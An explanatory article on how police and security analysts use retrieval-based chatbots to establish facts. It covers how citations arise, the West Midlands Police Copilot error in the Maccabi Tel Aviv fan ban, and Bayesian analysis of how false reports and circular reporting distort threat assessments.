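# Language models as evidence-gatherers in threat investigations, and how their errors spread

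## What it means to use a chatbot to establish a fact

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one word or piece of a word at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. A chatbot is a language model that people use by exchanging messages with it. Security staff widely use OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Police officers, intelligence analysts and computer-security teams use chatbots to draft and summarise, and some also use them to establish facts, such as whether a protest group has a record of violence, which company a gang of hackers attacked first, or how many people came to a march. The answers go into threat assessments and incident records that other people act on.

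An analyst who has established a fact can tell a colleague how he knows it. If he writes that a group attacked a police line, he should be able to point to a witness, a video or a court record. A chatbot's answer comes with links that appear to provide the same kind of support, and sometimes they do. To tell whether they do, the analyst has to know how the system produced the answer.

### From question to cited answer

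On its own, a language model answers from what it learned in training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model a frozen snapshot of world knowledge. It lacks information that appeared after its training text was collected, and it does badly on rare or private information. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents when the user asks a question and gives the model passages from them along with the question. A chatbot that works this way is called a retrieval-augmented chatbot.

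Before anyone asks a question, software converts pages into clean text, cuts the text into short overlapping chunks and stores each chunk in two forms. One is used for exact matching, which suits names and serial numbers. The other, an embedding, is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar lists, so a search for "riot" can find a page about "disorder".

When an analyst asks a question, the system rewrites it into searches. It may split a complicated question into parts or add synonyms. In one technique, the model first guesses an answer and then looks for passages that resemble the guess, which is efficient if the guess is good but misdirects the search if it is bad. According to Microsoft, Copilot sends the Bing search engine a few words drawn from the prompt, and sends the whole prompt only if it is already very brief. The qualifications in a long, careful prompt may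 therefore never reach the search engine.

The search returns candidates, 200 of them in the textbook's sample program, and a slower, more accurate model puts them in order. Only the top few go forward (eight in that program). A common way to score a passage is by the angle between two lists of numbers, q for the query and d for the passage:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score approaches 1 as the vectors for the question and the passage come closer to pointing the same way. It measures only whether the passage is about the question, so a false page on exactly the right subject can outrank a true page on a neighbouring one. Systems can partly correct for this, for instance by preferring recent or specialist sources, but only if their developers build in that preference.

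The model now writes an answer from the remaining passages, with a citation for each claim. If the passages do not settle the question, van Duijn and colleagues advise designers to have the model decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or ask for clarification. A model can instead write a fluent answer from its training, or misstate the passages, and produce a hallucination, which is a statement that nothing in its sources supports. After using Copilot, West Midlands Police included a hallucination, a football match that never took place, in a report on visiting fans.

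Microsoft explains that Copilot places each citation next to the text it belongs to, and that a button under the answer shows the exact query and the sources. The query is worth reading first because it shows what the system searched for. A citation means that the system associated a page with a sentence, without any person having compared the two.

A research agent extends this process by running many searches and writing a long cited report, often using several cooperating models. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, divides the work into planning, developing sub-questions, exploring the web and writing up. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one design in detail. An orchestrator plans the work and lists tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Reader models extract snippets from the documents, with citations, and an aggregator merges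 the snippets for each task into a mini-report. The system then either sets new tasks to fill the gaps or passes the mini-reports to a writer model, which writes the final text.

The loop helps because a second or third search can find what the first one missed. But the writer works from mini-reports, so a sentence on a web page may pass through a reader, an aggregator and a writer before a human sees it, and any of the three could drop a word like "reportedly".

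### What the analyst adds

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is intelligence that analysts draw from publicly available material such as news reports, social media, court files and company registers. As in other intelligence work, analysts start with raw information, like a post, a web page or a phone call from a witness. They rate the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information separately. For example, a police force's website may be a reliable source but still carry an implausible figure.

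The analyst uses graded items to build an assessment, a judgement about what the information means and what is likely to happen. A threat assessment covers who might harm whom, how, and how likely it is. Somebody else usually decides what to do, such as a commander who sets the number of officers or a company that shuts down a server. Afterwards someone writes the record, which includes incident classification, or categorizing the event by features such as its cause, the actor behind it, its severity or the type of harm. These records matter because the next analyst treats them as information.

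A chatbot's answer belongs at the start of this sequence, with the raw information, because nobody has graded anything in it. It reads like finished intelligence because it is orderly and footnoted, but an analyst who first uses it at the assessment stage has skipped the grading without noticing.

How much a model's errors matter depends on what the analyst uses it for. He may use it to find a page, which he then reads as he would any other, so a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes. He may use it to summarise a page he already has, in which case he can compare the summary with the original. Or he may use it to establish a fact, copying a sentence from the answer into his assessment with no other evidence for it. The question and the reply can be identical in all three cases, and the difference is whether he then reads the source.

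### Where errors enter

In an invented case, a group called the Quayside League held a rally in the town of Port Ansel in May. A fight broke out two streets away, and a court later found that no League member took part. An analyst preparing for the League's next rally wants to know whether the group is violent.

| Where the error enters | Invented example |
|---|---|
| A loaded question | The analyst types "list the League's violent incidents", and the system searches for violence only. |
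| A missed page | The court's ruling ranks ninth, and the model receives eight passages. |
| A false page | A rival group's blog describes a stabbing at the rally that never happened. |
| A distorted summary | A newspaper reports a fight near the rally; the answer has League members fighting. |
| A wrong citation | The answer reports twelve arrests and links to a police notice about road closures. |
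| A lost caveat | "Police are checking an unconfirmed report of a knife" turns into "a man carried a knife". |
| A reader who does not check | The analyst sees four links, opens none and pastes the paragraph into his assessment. |

These errors need different checks. The analyst can catch a distorted summary, a wrong citation or a lost caveat by comparing the answer with the cited page. That comparison will not reveal a problem with the rival's blog, because the answer matches the blog, so he also has to ask who runs it and how the writer would know. A loaded question or a missed page is harder to notice, since every sentence in the answer may be true and properly cited even though the answer leaves out the court's ruling. He will find the ruling only if he searches again in different words or already suspects that it exists.

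### True, supported and well sourced

People who say that a chatbot's answer "checks out" may mean that the claim is true, that it has citation support (the cited page contains the information in the claim), or that the source is reliable, with a good record and a way of knowing. Any one of these can hold without the other two.

Suppose the answer gives the correct date of the Port Ansel rally but links to an anonymous forum thread with no date in it. The claim is true, but the thread doesn't support it and isn't a reliable source. Van Duijn and colleagues note that, in practice, a system can retrieve irrelevant documents and still guess right. The claim about the stabbing matches the rival's blog it cites, so it has citation support, but it is false and the blog is worthless as a source. The claim about twelve arrests links to a police notice. The police are a reliable source on arrests,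 but the notice is about road closures and the arrests never happened.

The confusion matters when someone quotes a score. One standard measure of retrieval systems is faithfulness, the share of outputs that follow from the retrieved text. A chatbot that only repeated the rival's blog word for word would score a perfect 1. An analyst can infer from a high score that the system reads its pages accurately, but he still has to find out whether those pages are reliable. The opposite mistake is to test a chatbot on questions with known answers, find it usually right, and conclude that the pages it links to support its answers.

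### How far the tools have spread

The available surveys measure AI use in general. They do not separate using a chatbot to find a page from relying on it to establish a fact, so they show how common the opportunity for error is but not how often analysts rely on a chatbot in this second way.

The best numbers come from computer security, where the SANS Institute, a training company, surveys practitioners every year. *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (SANS Institute, May 2026), which reported on a survey of 401 respondents, found that 45% of organisations used AI in their threat-intelligence programmes, chiefly to summarise data and write reports. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 78% of practitioners used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Incident investigation was now the most common use, at 47%, and 40% said that their teams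 wrote incident reports with generative AI. Copilot was the most common tool, at 53%, and 42% used ChatGPT.

Two other answers in Bromiley's survey are more relevant to establishing facts. About 39% of respondents described their organisation's use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy at all. About two-thirds said that an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. The error figures rely on respondents' memories, and "AI security tool" covers much more than chatbots. SANS Institute (2026) gives the sample as 536 practitioners and lists Microsoft and Google among the sponsors, which is a reason for some caution about the adoption figures but less reason to doubt the reported errors.

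Intelligence agencies publish little. Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, said in a speech on 9 April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgments and compare drafts against the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking". A week later, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said that no human was involved in writing the report. Defense One's account of the speech does not include that claim, and it is safer to repeat only that the CIA used AI to generate the report. In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a campaign group's study from November 2026, concludes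 only that the agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise and translate.

The National Policing Institute's *AI is already in your department* reports that 44% of American police agencies had given nobody AI-specific training. Information for England and Wales is patchy, partly because, as the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains, individual forces have run and paid for most of the work themselves. TechUK, a trade association, complained in December 2025 that there were no national figures on adoption. The closest substitute is a count by Content Guru (2025), a customer-service software vendor, which concluded from freedom-of-information requests that 59.5% of UK forces had tried or introduced generative AI, mostly for back-office work.

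That share has probably risen, since Copilot now comes with software that forces already have. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026), published in August, announced that forces can get Copilot through their national Microsoft agreement. It also announced a course of about ten minutes that tells officers to consider the "source, sense and impact" of what Copilot produces. Kent Police (2026) had already given all staff the basic version, which can draw on the public web, in January. The force's rules bar staff from using Copilot to create or improve anything in the evidential chain, such as witness statements. In June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported that police across England and Wales had paused AI use in court statements over worries about accuracy. But Kent Police expressly allow staff to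 use Copilot to analyse intelligence and compile briefings if they check the result and verify its source. Using it for a threat assessment is therefore permitted, and the main safeguard is the user's own check.

Greater Manchester Police (2026) has been testing a narrower assistant since July 2025, first in Rochdale and later also in Tameside. It answers only from a library of policies and official guidance that the force's own staff maintain, and gives no answer when the library has none. This keeps out the rival's blog, but it also means the assistant can't help with a question about next week's rally. Officers can use Copilot for that, which the force also makes available to everyone. In May 2026 the force had no specific AI training and kept no central count of how often an AI tool's output had turned out to be wrong.

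## The West Midlands Police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in the Europa League. No Maccabi supporters had tickets. Three weeks earlier West Midlands Police had recommended barring them, and Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on safety at large events, had agreed. British authorities rarely exclude all away fans, and the prime minister called the decision wrong on the day it came out. The force's written case for the ban cited a match that had never taken place, and in January 2026 the chief constable admitted that the reference to it came from Microsoft Copilot.

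The row reached Parliament, so there is unusually extensive evidence about what was wrong with the police's case and where the errors came from. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, gave the home secretary interim findings. His team worked from about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the meetings. The Home Affairs Committee, made up of MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, also saw police material that remains confidential. Its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), goes further than Cooke in its conclusions about AI.

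### How the force came to recommend a ban

The clubs learned at the end of August that they would meet, and the force at first planned to admit the away fans. British police run these operations through a gold commander, who sets the strategy, a silver commander, who plans the tactics, and bronze commanders, who each run one part of the operation.

On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK, and it returned a match against West Ham on 9 November 2023. Craig Guildford (2026), then chief constable, gave the date of this search in a letter to MPs. The manager emailed the result to the silver commander the same day and briefed it to the first gold meeting on 17 September, and the silver commander put it in his plan. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism and a leader of travelling football fans, corrected it in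 the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). West Ham played Olympiacos of Greece that day, while Maccabi, he thought, were playing a Ukrainian team. Maccabi's last match in England was at Chelsea, with 3,000 of their fans present.

In early September, the force also received real, high-confidence intelligence of a call among some people in Birmingham to "arm themselves" before the match. It still expected to host the fans.

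On 1 October, Chief Inspector Mick Wilkinson, the head of the force's football unit, spoke by video to the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. That match had led to serious disorder. Nobody recorded the call. Wilkinson took handwritten notes, briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next, typed the notes into an email on 9 October and disposed of the originals. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how Wilkinson had understood it. After the call, and after reading several official Dutch reports, the force turned against admitting the away fans. The national football policing unit, in a review, described the call as the "tipping point".

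The force then made its case to the safety advisory group four times, twice orally and twice in writing. On 7 October the silver commander gave an oral briefing that Cooke judged materially accurate, apart from a colleague's remark about how many Palestinian flags Maccabi fans had burned. The next day the gold commander asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the gold commander answered in a letter on 10 October. According to the Home Affairs Committee, this letter contained questionable information about Amsterdam, some of it from an AI search. The committee quotes the letter's claims that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 police, that "people were thrown into the river", and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities, but does not specify which came from AI.

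On 16 October officers gave the group another oral briefing, without repeating the letter's errors, and the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi no tickets. After the public criticism, the chair asked for a written report so that the group could reconsider the question. The silver commander wrote the report, the group received it on 24 October, and the ban stood. The group first read about the West Ham match in this report, though the commanders had known of the match for seven weeks.

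### Eight statements and their origins

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements from the report of 24 October.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Origin, as far as published |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match | Copilot, as the force has admitted |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Ajax match | The Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 | People |
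| Over 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli army | Several sources merged and presented as fact | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports have three incidents involving flags | Unclear |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
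| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Unclear, possibly Copilot |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Unclear |

Only the first of these is confirmed to have come from Copilot. The case for suspecting four others depends on a footnote. The Home Affairs Committee wrote that, on confidential evidence, "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam began with a Copilot query, and that senior officers later quoted this information to MPs. The footnote cites a question in which one of the MPs, Paul Kohler, put four claims to Guildford: the 500 to 600 fans, the 200 with army links, the people in the river and the assaults on taxi drivers. These four seem the most likely to have come from Copilot, but the committee did not specifically attribute any of them to it.

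Guildford gave a different source for much of the same material. He told MPs in December that the Dutch commanders had described attacks on taxi drivers, torn flags and people thrown into the river. Both accounts could be partly true if Copilot repeated or embellished what officers thought they had heard on the call. Wilkinson's original notes might have shown where the material came from.

People produced the figure of 5,000 officers, though they disagree about how. According to Guildford, the silver commander estimated how many officers the Dutch would have needed over three or four days. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the 5,000 they mentioned on the call was the number deployed in Paris for an Israeli national team match. According to the force's own records, the Dutch gave a figure of about 2,000 for Amsterdam, and the gold commander used that number in the letter.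 Two weeks later the silver commander wrote 5,000, and Guildford confirmed that nobody had checked it with Amsterdam.

Mann also believed that somebody had reached the figure of 500 to 600 fans by adding together two separate groups described in Dutch reports. One was a group of 50 to 70 Maccabi supporters who were involved in trouble the night before the match, and the other was 400 supporters in a casino, where people were waiting outside to ambush them. The total is only 450 to 470, so this doesn't fully account for the figure. If he is right, though, the police counted several hundred potential victims as attackers. A person could add the two groups together by mistake as easily as a chatbot could.

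### From the report to the press office and Parliament

The claims spread beyond the advisory group's papers. An officer told Cooke that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report. In a recorded briefing for the officers who would police the match, the silver commander said the decisions were about "the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans", although the group had also weighed protests and other risks. On 21 November Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who had taken over as gold commander the day after the ban, wrote to MPs that 500 to 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities. By then the figure had appeared in an official report and an official letter, so it sounded well established.

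The people who appeared to check the story all relied on the force's own version. The national football policing unit reviewed the force's decisions on 20 October, and Guildford later cited this review to MPs as independent support. But in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the head of the review, Chief Constable Mark Roberts, acknowledged that its passage on Maccabi fans ripping down flags used information from West Midlands Police. When the policing minister raised concerns, Guildford replied that he had questioned the officer who spoke to the Dutch and was satisfied with his account (West Midlands Police, 2025). The elected police and crime commissioner told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. Analysts call this circular reporting, where several reports look independent but come from one source.

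Mann had travelled to Amsterdam, interviewed the people involved and sent an independent report to the national unit by June 2025. Roberts did not pass it on to the force, because he thought the call with the Dutch police had superseded it. He also told MPs that he had not read the details of that call until 20 October, four days after the ban.

A Sunday newspaper asked the Dutch police about the leaked report, which the reviewers had not done, and the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. MPs then questioned Guildford twice about the West Ham match. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping", and when Kohler suggested an AI search he answered "No, not at all". On 6 January he said "We do not use AI" and that an officer had found nothing about the match in the national football database and had googled it. O'Hara also told the committee that no AI had been involved.

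Guildford's correction followed on 12 January, and Birmingham Live's *West Midlands police chief's second apology to MPs in full* (2026) reprints it. He wrote that he had learned of the Copilot search only on the previous Friday, 9 January, and had honestly believed his earlier account of a Google search. That account had some basis, since his later letter mentions a Google search by the force's football officer as well as the Copilot search. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, but they were less forgiving about staff using Copilot without authorisation and about the chief constable going before Parliament unaware of it. People within the force had known by 6 January, and an MP had first asked him about AI five weeks before he appeared.

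### Did AI cause the ban?

Short accounts of the case often claim that it did. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, for example, goes on to place that error "behind decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans". (The article also has the match taking place behind closed doors, when the ban applied only to away supporters.)

The entry about the West Ham match almost certainly did not lead to the ban. It gave an opponent, a competition and a date, and did not mention violence. The commanders had it for nearly four weeks while they were still planning to let the fans in, and the advisory group did not see it until after the decision. These dates support Guildford's statement that the search was "completely irrelevant" to the ban, although he had an interest in saying so.

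The AI-gathered claims about Amsterdam are harder to dismiss as an influence on the ban. The police's view of events there was the deciding factor, and the committee found that some of that view came from Copilot. At least some of the Copilot material was in the letter the chair received six days before the ban. Cooke noted that officers did not repeat the letter's errors on 16 October, but he assumed that the errors were in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

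However, the force had made up its mind before the gold commander wrote the letter defending its position. By 8 October he was asking the group to reconsider away fans, and the national football unit was telling the Home Office that it expected no away fans. The date of the Copilot query about Amsterdam would be the most useful evidence of whether it influenced the force's decision, but the committee does not give it. If somebody ran the query before 1 October, false claims about the fans could have influenced how the force understood the Dutch commanders. A query run on 9 or 10 October to answer the chair would have supplied arguments for a conclusion that the force had already reached.

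The force also had reasons for a ban that did not come from AI. Visiting fans of the Polish club Legia Warsaw had caused serious disorder at Villa's ground in 2023, and the force had the intelligence about locals arming themselves. It would probably have recommended a ban without Copilot, but the false claims made its written case look much stronger than the evidence justified.

### Why nobody caught the errors

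Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. He concluded that it affected both the content of the police's assessments and how strongly they stated them. The pattern of errors supports him, because careless mistakes should sometimes make a group look better and sometimes worse. Apart from the neutral error about the West Ham match, all seven errors made the disorder in Amsterdam look larger or the Maccabi fans look more to blame for it.

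The force also overlooked evidence that could have corrected its mistakes. It asked only the Dutch police about Maccabi's supporters, although other countries had policed them more recently. Mann told MPs that the club had played 103 away matches in Europe, and that in 25 years the European football authority had fined it once for something that could be called violence, in Hungary in 2013. Mann opposed the ban, but the force could have looked up this record itself. The force had even less excuse for its claim about the river, because it had the official Dutch reports, which state that the person in the water was a Maccabi fan.

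MPs had suggested that officers searched online for reasons to ban the fans. O'Hara objected that the search which produced the West Ham match came at the very start, when everyone expected the fans to attend, and the dates in Guildford's letter support this. The best-known error in the case therefore did not begin as an attempt to justify a ban, though this does not settle whether the claims about Amsterdam did.

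Cooke also found that some of the material in the October report had bypassed the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in writing the report. As Wilkinson told MPs, information becomes intelligence only after somebody has assessed it, and Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated all the material it relied on. But the bypass explains the West Ham match less well, because the intelligence manager ran that search and briefed the result. Sending an item through the intelligence structure achieves little unless somebody there asks where it came from, as source grading would have required.

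A phone call to the Metropolitan Police would also have exposed the error. Mann observed that if Maccabi had visited London two years earlier, the force would have a report on how their fans behaved, and anyone assessing those fans would want to read it. Nobody asked for one, and Guildford explained that the match was irrelevant, even though the West Midlands report had included it.

The Home Affairs Committee found that the safety advisory group had not challenged the police enough, given that the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The group's members were reluctant to second-guess the police on a matter of policing, and the force had sent an unusually large and senior delegation. The chair did press for better evidence, asking for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group might place on it. But such requests gave the police the chance, in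 the committee's words, "to further harden their evidence". The two oral briefings were largely accurate, the letter of 10 October had several errors, and the report of 24 October had more. Each time the group asked for a fuller justification, the police added detail, and nobody on either side compared the new detail with the Dutch reports.

### The missing query

Nobody appears to have published the text of either Copilot query. Guildford gave the purpose of the query about Maccabi's last visit, but not its wording, Copilot's answer or any links that came with it. The query about Amsterdam has no stated purpose.

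This limits what anyone can learn from the case about chatbots. The purpose that Guildford described is neutral, and the search came before the force had turned against the fans, so the case is not a clear example of a loaded question getting a loaded answer. The wording would matter more for Amsterdam. Asking "What violence did Maccabi fans commit at the Ajax match?" instead of "What happened at the Ajax match?" would presume that the fans were violent, and it is not known whether anyone typed a question like that.

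It is also uncertain whether the match was a hallucination in the strict sense. A member of the force described it to the inspectors as "an AI hallucination", which is plausible. If Mann remembered correctly, West Ham and Maccabi both played on that date, and a model could easily have merged the two fixtures into one. But if a web page had already merged them, Copilot accurately reported a source that was wrong. The links would show which of these happened, and whether the intelligence manager could have found the mistake by clicking on one.

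### What happened afterwards

The home secretary received Cooke's letter on 14 January 2026 and told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later. The acting chief constable, Scott Green, suspended some of the force's AI tools, according to the commissioner's statement in the Joint Audit Committee's *Publication of Statement of Accounts 2025/26 Annual Governance Statements* (2026). The commissioner was concerned that Copilot had produced a hallucination and that nobody had checked it against other sources. He wanted oversight in place before the force used the tools again.

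Elsewhere AI quickly became a side issue. None of the five recommendations the MPs made in February, which covered community trust, transparency and the running of safety advisory groups, mentions AI. In its April reply to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the government said the Cabinet Office was rewriting the guidance for these groups to help them challenge what the police tell them. It put off larger changes until the inspectorate had finished its work. Cooke had intended to brief the home secretary again before leaving office at the end of March. In late June, *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026) still cited only Cooke's January letter, in which he warned that his views might change as new information came in.

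The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), opened an investigation in January and has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. On 26 August it announced that it had served notices on Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member face a possible charge of gross misconduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from "AI searches" and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A notice does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The IOPC also describes the report of 24 October as having "underpinned" the ban, but the group had agreed the ban eight days earlier, so the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep it.

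In a separate case, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), drawing on the BBC, reports that the IOPC is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective who allegedly used Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026 to assess risk, form policy decisions and justify decisions in criminal investigations. Derbyshire Constabulary had approved Copilot for drafting and summarising, but had barred staff from entering operational or personal data. The detective allegedly entered such data too. The IOPC has made no finding. If the allegation is true, this reliance differed from that in Birmingham because the detective asked Copilot for judgements as well as facts.

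### Causes and frequency

An inquiry like Cooke's is good at establishing when a claim first appeared and how far it departs from the evidence. His inspectors could listen to recordings, interview the Dutch commanders and compare documents. They had much less evidence about causes. No one can test whether the group would still have banned the fans in October 2025 if Copilot had not been used. Cooke also inferred confirmation bias from a pattern of errors and omissions. That inference is reasonable, but a muddled phone call and a hurriedly written report could also explain some of the pattern.

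The case is very weak evidence of how often police staff take false facts from chatbots. Estimating that would require counting how many facts they took from Copilot over some period and how many were wrong, which neither inquiry set out to do. This error came to light because the ban angered the prime minister, somebody leaked the report, journalists telephoned Amsterdam and MPs held two hearings. It also helped that the error was an invented football match, which any supporter could quickly look up. An invented detail about a suspect's associates, in a routine briefing that nobody outside the force reads, would probably have gone undetected.

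## How one false item changes a conclusion

No inquiry can settle whether Birmingham would have banned the Maccabi fans without Copilot, but we can use probability theory to work out how far one report should move a careful analyst, given how often reports of that kind are wrong. The answer depends a great deal on how often the source reports things that never happened, and much less on how often it misses things that did.

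### Weighing a fact

The analyst in the invented Port Ansel case is preparing for the Quayside League's next rally. His hypothesis, H, is that the League intends to start a fight there. He initially gives H a probability of 0.2, perhaps because about one in five similar groups has started a fight. He then learns that League members carried weapons to an earlier rally, an event he calls D. He thinks the probability of D is 0.8 if the group wanted a fight and 0.1 if it was peaceful, since a few members of a peaceful group may still carry knives.

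He can combine these numbers using Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four.

odds of H after learning D = odds of H before × P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

P(D | H) means the probability of D if H is true. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 2, and the probability of a planned fight rises from 20% to 67%.

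A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them. The 0.8 alone therefore doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. If peaceful groups also brought weapons to 80% of their rallies, the ratio would be 1 and the discovery would not be evidence either way.

### A report is not the event

But the analyst only read a chatbot's answer that mentioned weapons and did not see any himself. *Intelligence Analysis Connecting the Dots*, a textbook co-written by the evidence scholar David Schum, uses separate symbols for an event and for a source's report of it, because the report does not guarantee that the event happened. Reasoning from a report to an event, and from the event to a hypothesis, is called cascaded inference. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, by Schum and Martin, studies it in court trials, where jurors must decide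 both how far to believe a witness and what the testimony would prove if true.

A report of weapons, R, can come about in two ways. Either there were weapons and the source reported them, or there were none and it reported them anyway. Let h be the chance of a report when the event is real, and f the chance of a report when it is not. Then

P(R | H) = h·P(D | H) + f·P(not D | H)

and the same formula with "not H" in place of H gives the other half of the likelihood ratio. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, a study for the US Army, credits the formula to Schum and a colleague, W. M. DuCharme.

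Suppose first that the source is good, with h = 0.95 and f = 0.05. If the League wants a fight, the chance of a report is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. If it does not, the chance is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. The likelihood ratio is 0.77 / 0.14 = 5.5, so the analyst should end at 58% instead of 67%.

If f is 0.3, the two chances become 0.82 and 0.365, the ratio drops to about 2.2, and the conclusion is 36%. The source still reports 95% of real weapons, but half of its reports of weapons would be false, because rallies without weapons are about three times as common as rallies with them.

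Here f is the chance that this search, on this question, would turn up a report of weapons if there had been none. An f of 0.3 may therefore be reasonable even for a modern chatbot with a lower general error rate. A question that presumes weapons can raise f, and so can a blog run by a rival group, even if the chatbot summarises the blog perfectly.

Each extra link in the chain weakens the evidence. If a newspaper with h = 0.95 and f = 0.05 covers the rally, and a chatbot with the same rates reads the newspaper, the likelihood ratio falls from 5.5 to 4.2 and the probability of a fight falls to 51%. A third such link, say a colleague who summarises the chatbot's answer, brings it to 46%, so the analyst no longer thinks a fight more likely than not, even though nobody in the chain was careless. Research agents that pass text from one model to another can add such links inside a single tool.

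### Why false reports cost more than missed ones

Equal changes in h and f can affect the conclusion differently, even though both count as "accuracy". The table makes the source worse by 0.25 in each direction, both for weapons at a rally and for something ten times rarer, such as a petrol bomb, which has probability 0.08 if the League wants a fight and 0.01 if it does not. Either discovery would have a likelihood ratio of 8 if it were seen with certainty.

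| Source | Weapons: ratio and conclusion | Petrol bomb: ratio and conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (h = 1, f = 0) | 8, 67% | 8, 67% |
| Good (h = 0.95, f = 0.05) | 5.5, 58% | 2.1, 34% |
| Misses more (h = 0.70, f = 0.05) | 5.0, 55% | 1.8, 31% |
| Invents more (h = 0.95, f = 0.30) | 2.2, 36% | 1.1, 22% |

Missing more real weapons barely changes how much a source's reports are worth as evidence. A source that misses a lot reports less often whether or not the League wants a fight, so most of the effect cancels out of the ratio. It cancels completely when f is zero, so a source that notices only one real weapon in ten but never invents any still gives the full ratio of 8 when it reports one. False reports don't cancel, because they come mainly from cases where there was no real weapon, and those are more common when the League is peaceful.

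This problem is much worse for rare events. Almost every rally passes without a petrol bomb, so even a 5% chance of a false report applies to nearly all of them. The good source's report of a petrol bomb raises the analyst's estimate only to 34%, although a petrol bomb would be as strong evidence as the weapons if he knew it was real. Threat analysts mostly deal with rare events, and the dramatic items are usually the ones they most want to include in an assessment.

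Missed reports matter when the analyst has found nothing. A source that reports no weapons gives him some reason to relax if it catches 95% of them, but almost no reason if it catches 10%.

### Counting one report three times

Suppose the analyst has the poor source's report (f = 0.3), which should raise his probability to 36%. A colleague puts the chatbot's answer in a briefing, and a neighbouring force quotes the briefing in its bulletin. The analyst now has three documents that mention weapons. If he treats them as independent, he multiplies the odds by about 2.2 three times, which raises them from 0.25 to about 2.8 and the probability to 74%.

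The correct figure is still 36%. The colleague would have repeated the chatbot's answer whether or not the League wanted a fight, so the briefing and the bulletin each have a likelihood ratio of 1. This is circular reporting, since all three documents come from one original source, and the analyst should count that source once.

The 74% should also look suspicious because it is higher than the 67% he would have reached if he had personally seen League members carrying the weapons. Reports of an event, however many there are, can't be stronger evidence than seeing the event itself.

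Multiplying the ratios in this way is right only for separate reports of separate incidents, not for several reports of the same event, even from independent witnesses. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) derives likelihood ratios for several unreliable sources who agree or disagree about whether something happened. If three sources with h = 0.95 and f = 0.3 make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three report weapons is 0.95³, or 0.857, if the weapons are real and 0.3³, or 0.027, if they are not. Using these values in place of h and f gives a likelihood ratio of 6.3 and a conclusion of 61%. The analyst gains a lot by finding independent sources, but still cannot pass 67%.

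If two of those three sources report weapons and the third, equally well placed, does not, the analyst should finish at about 17%, below where he started. These sources invent things fairly often but rarely miss a real event, so the one that doesn't mention weapons outweighs the two that do. If his search collected only pages that mention weapons, he would miss the third source.

### Curveball

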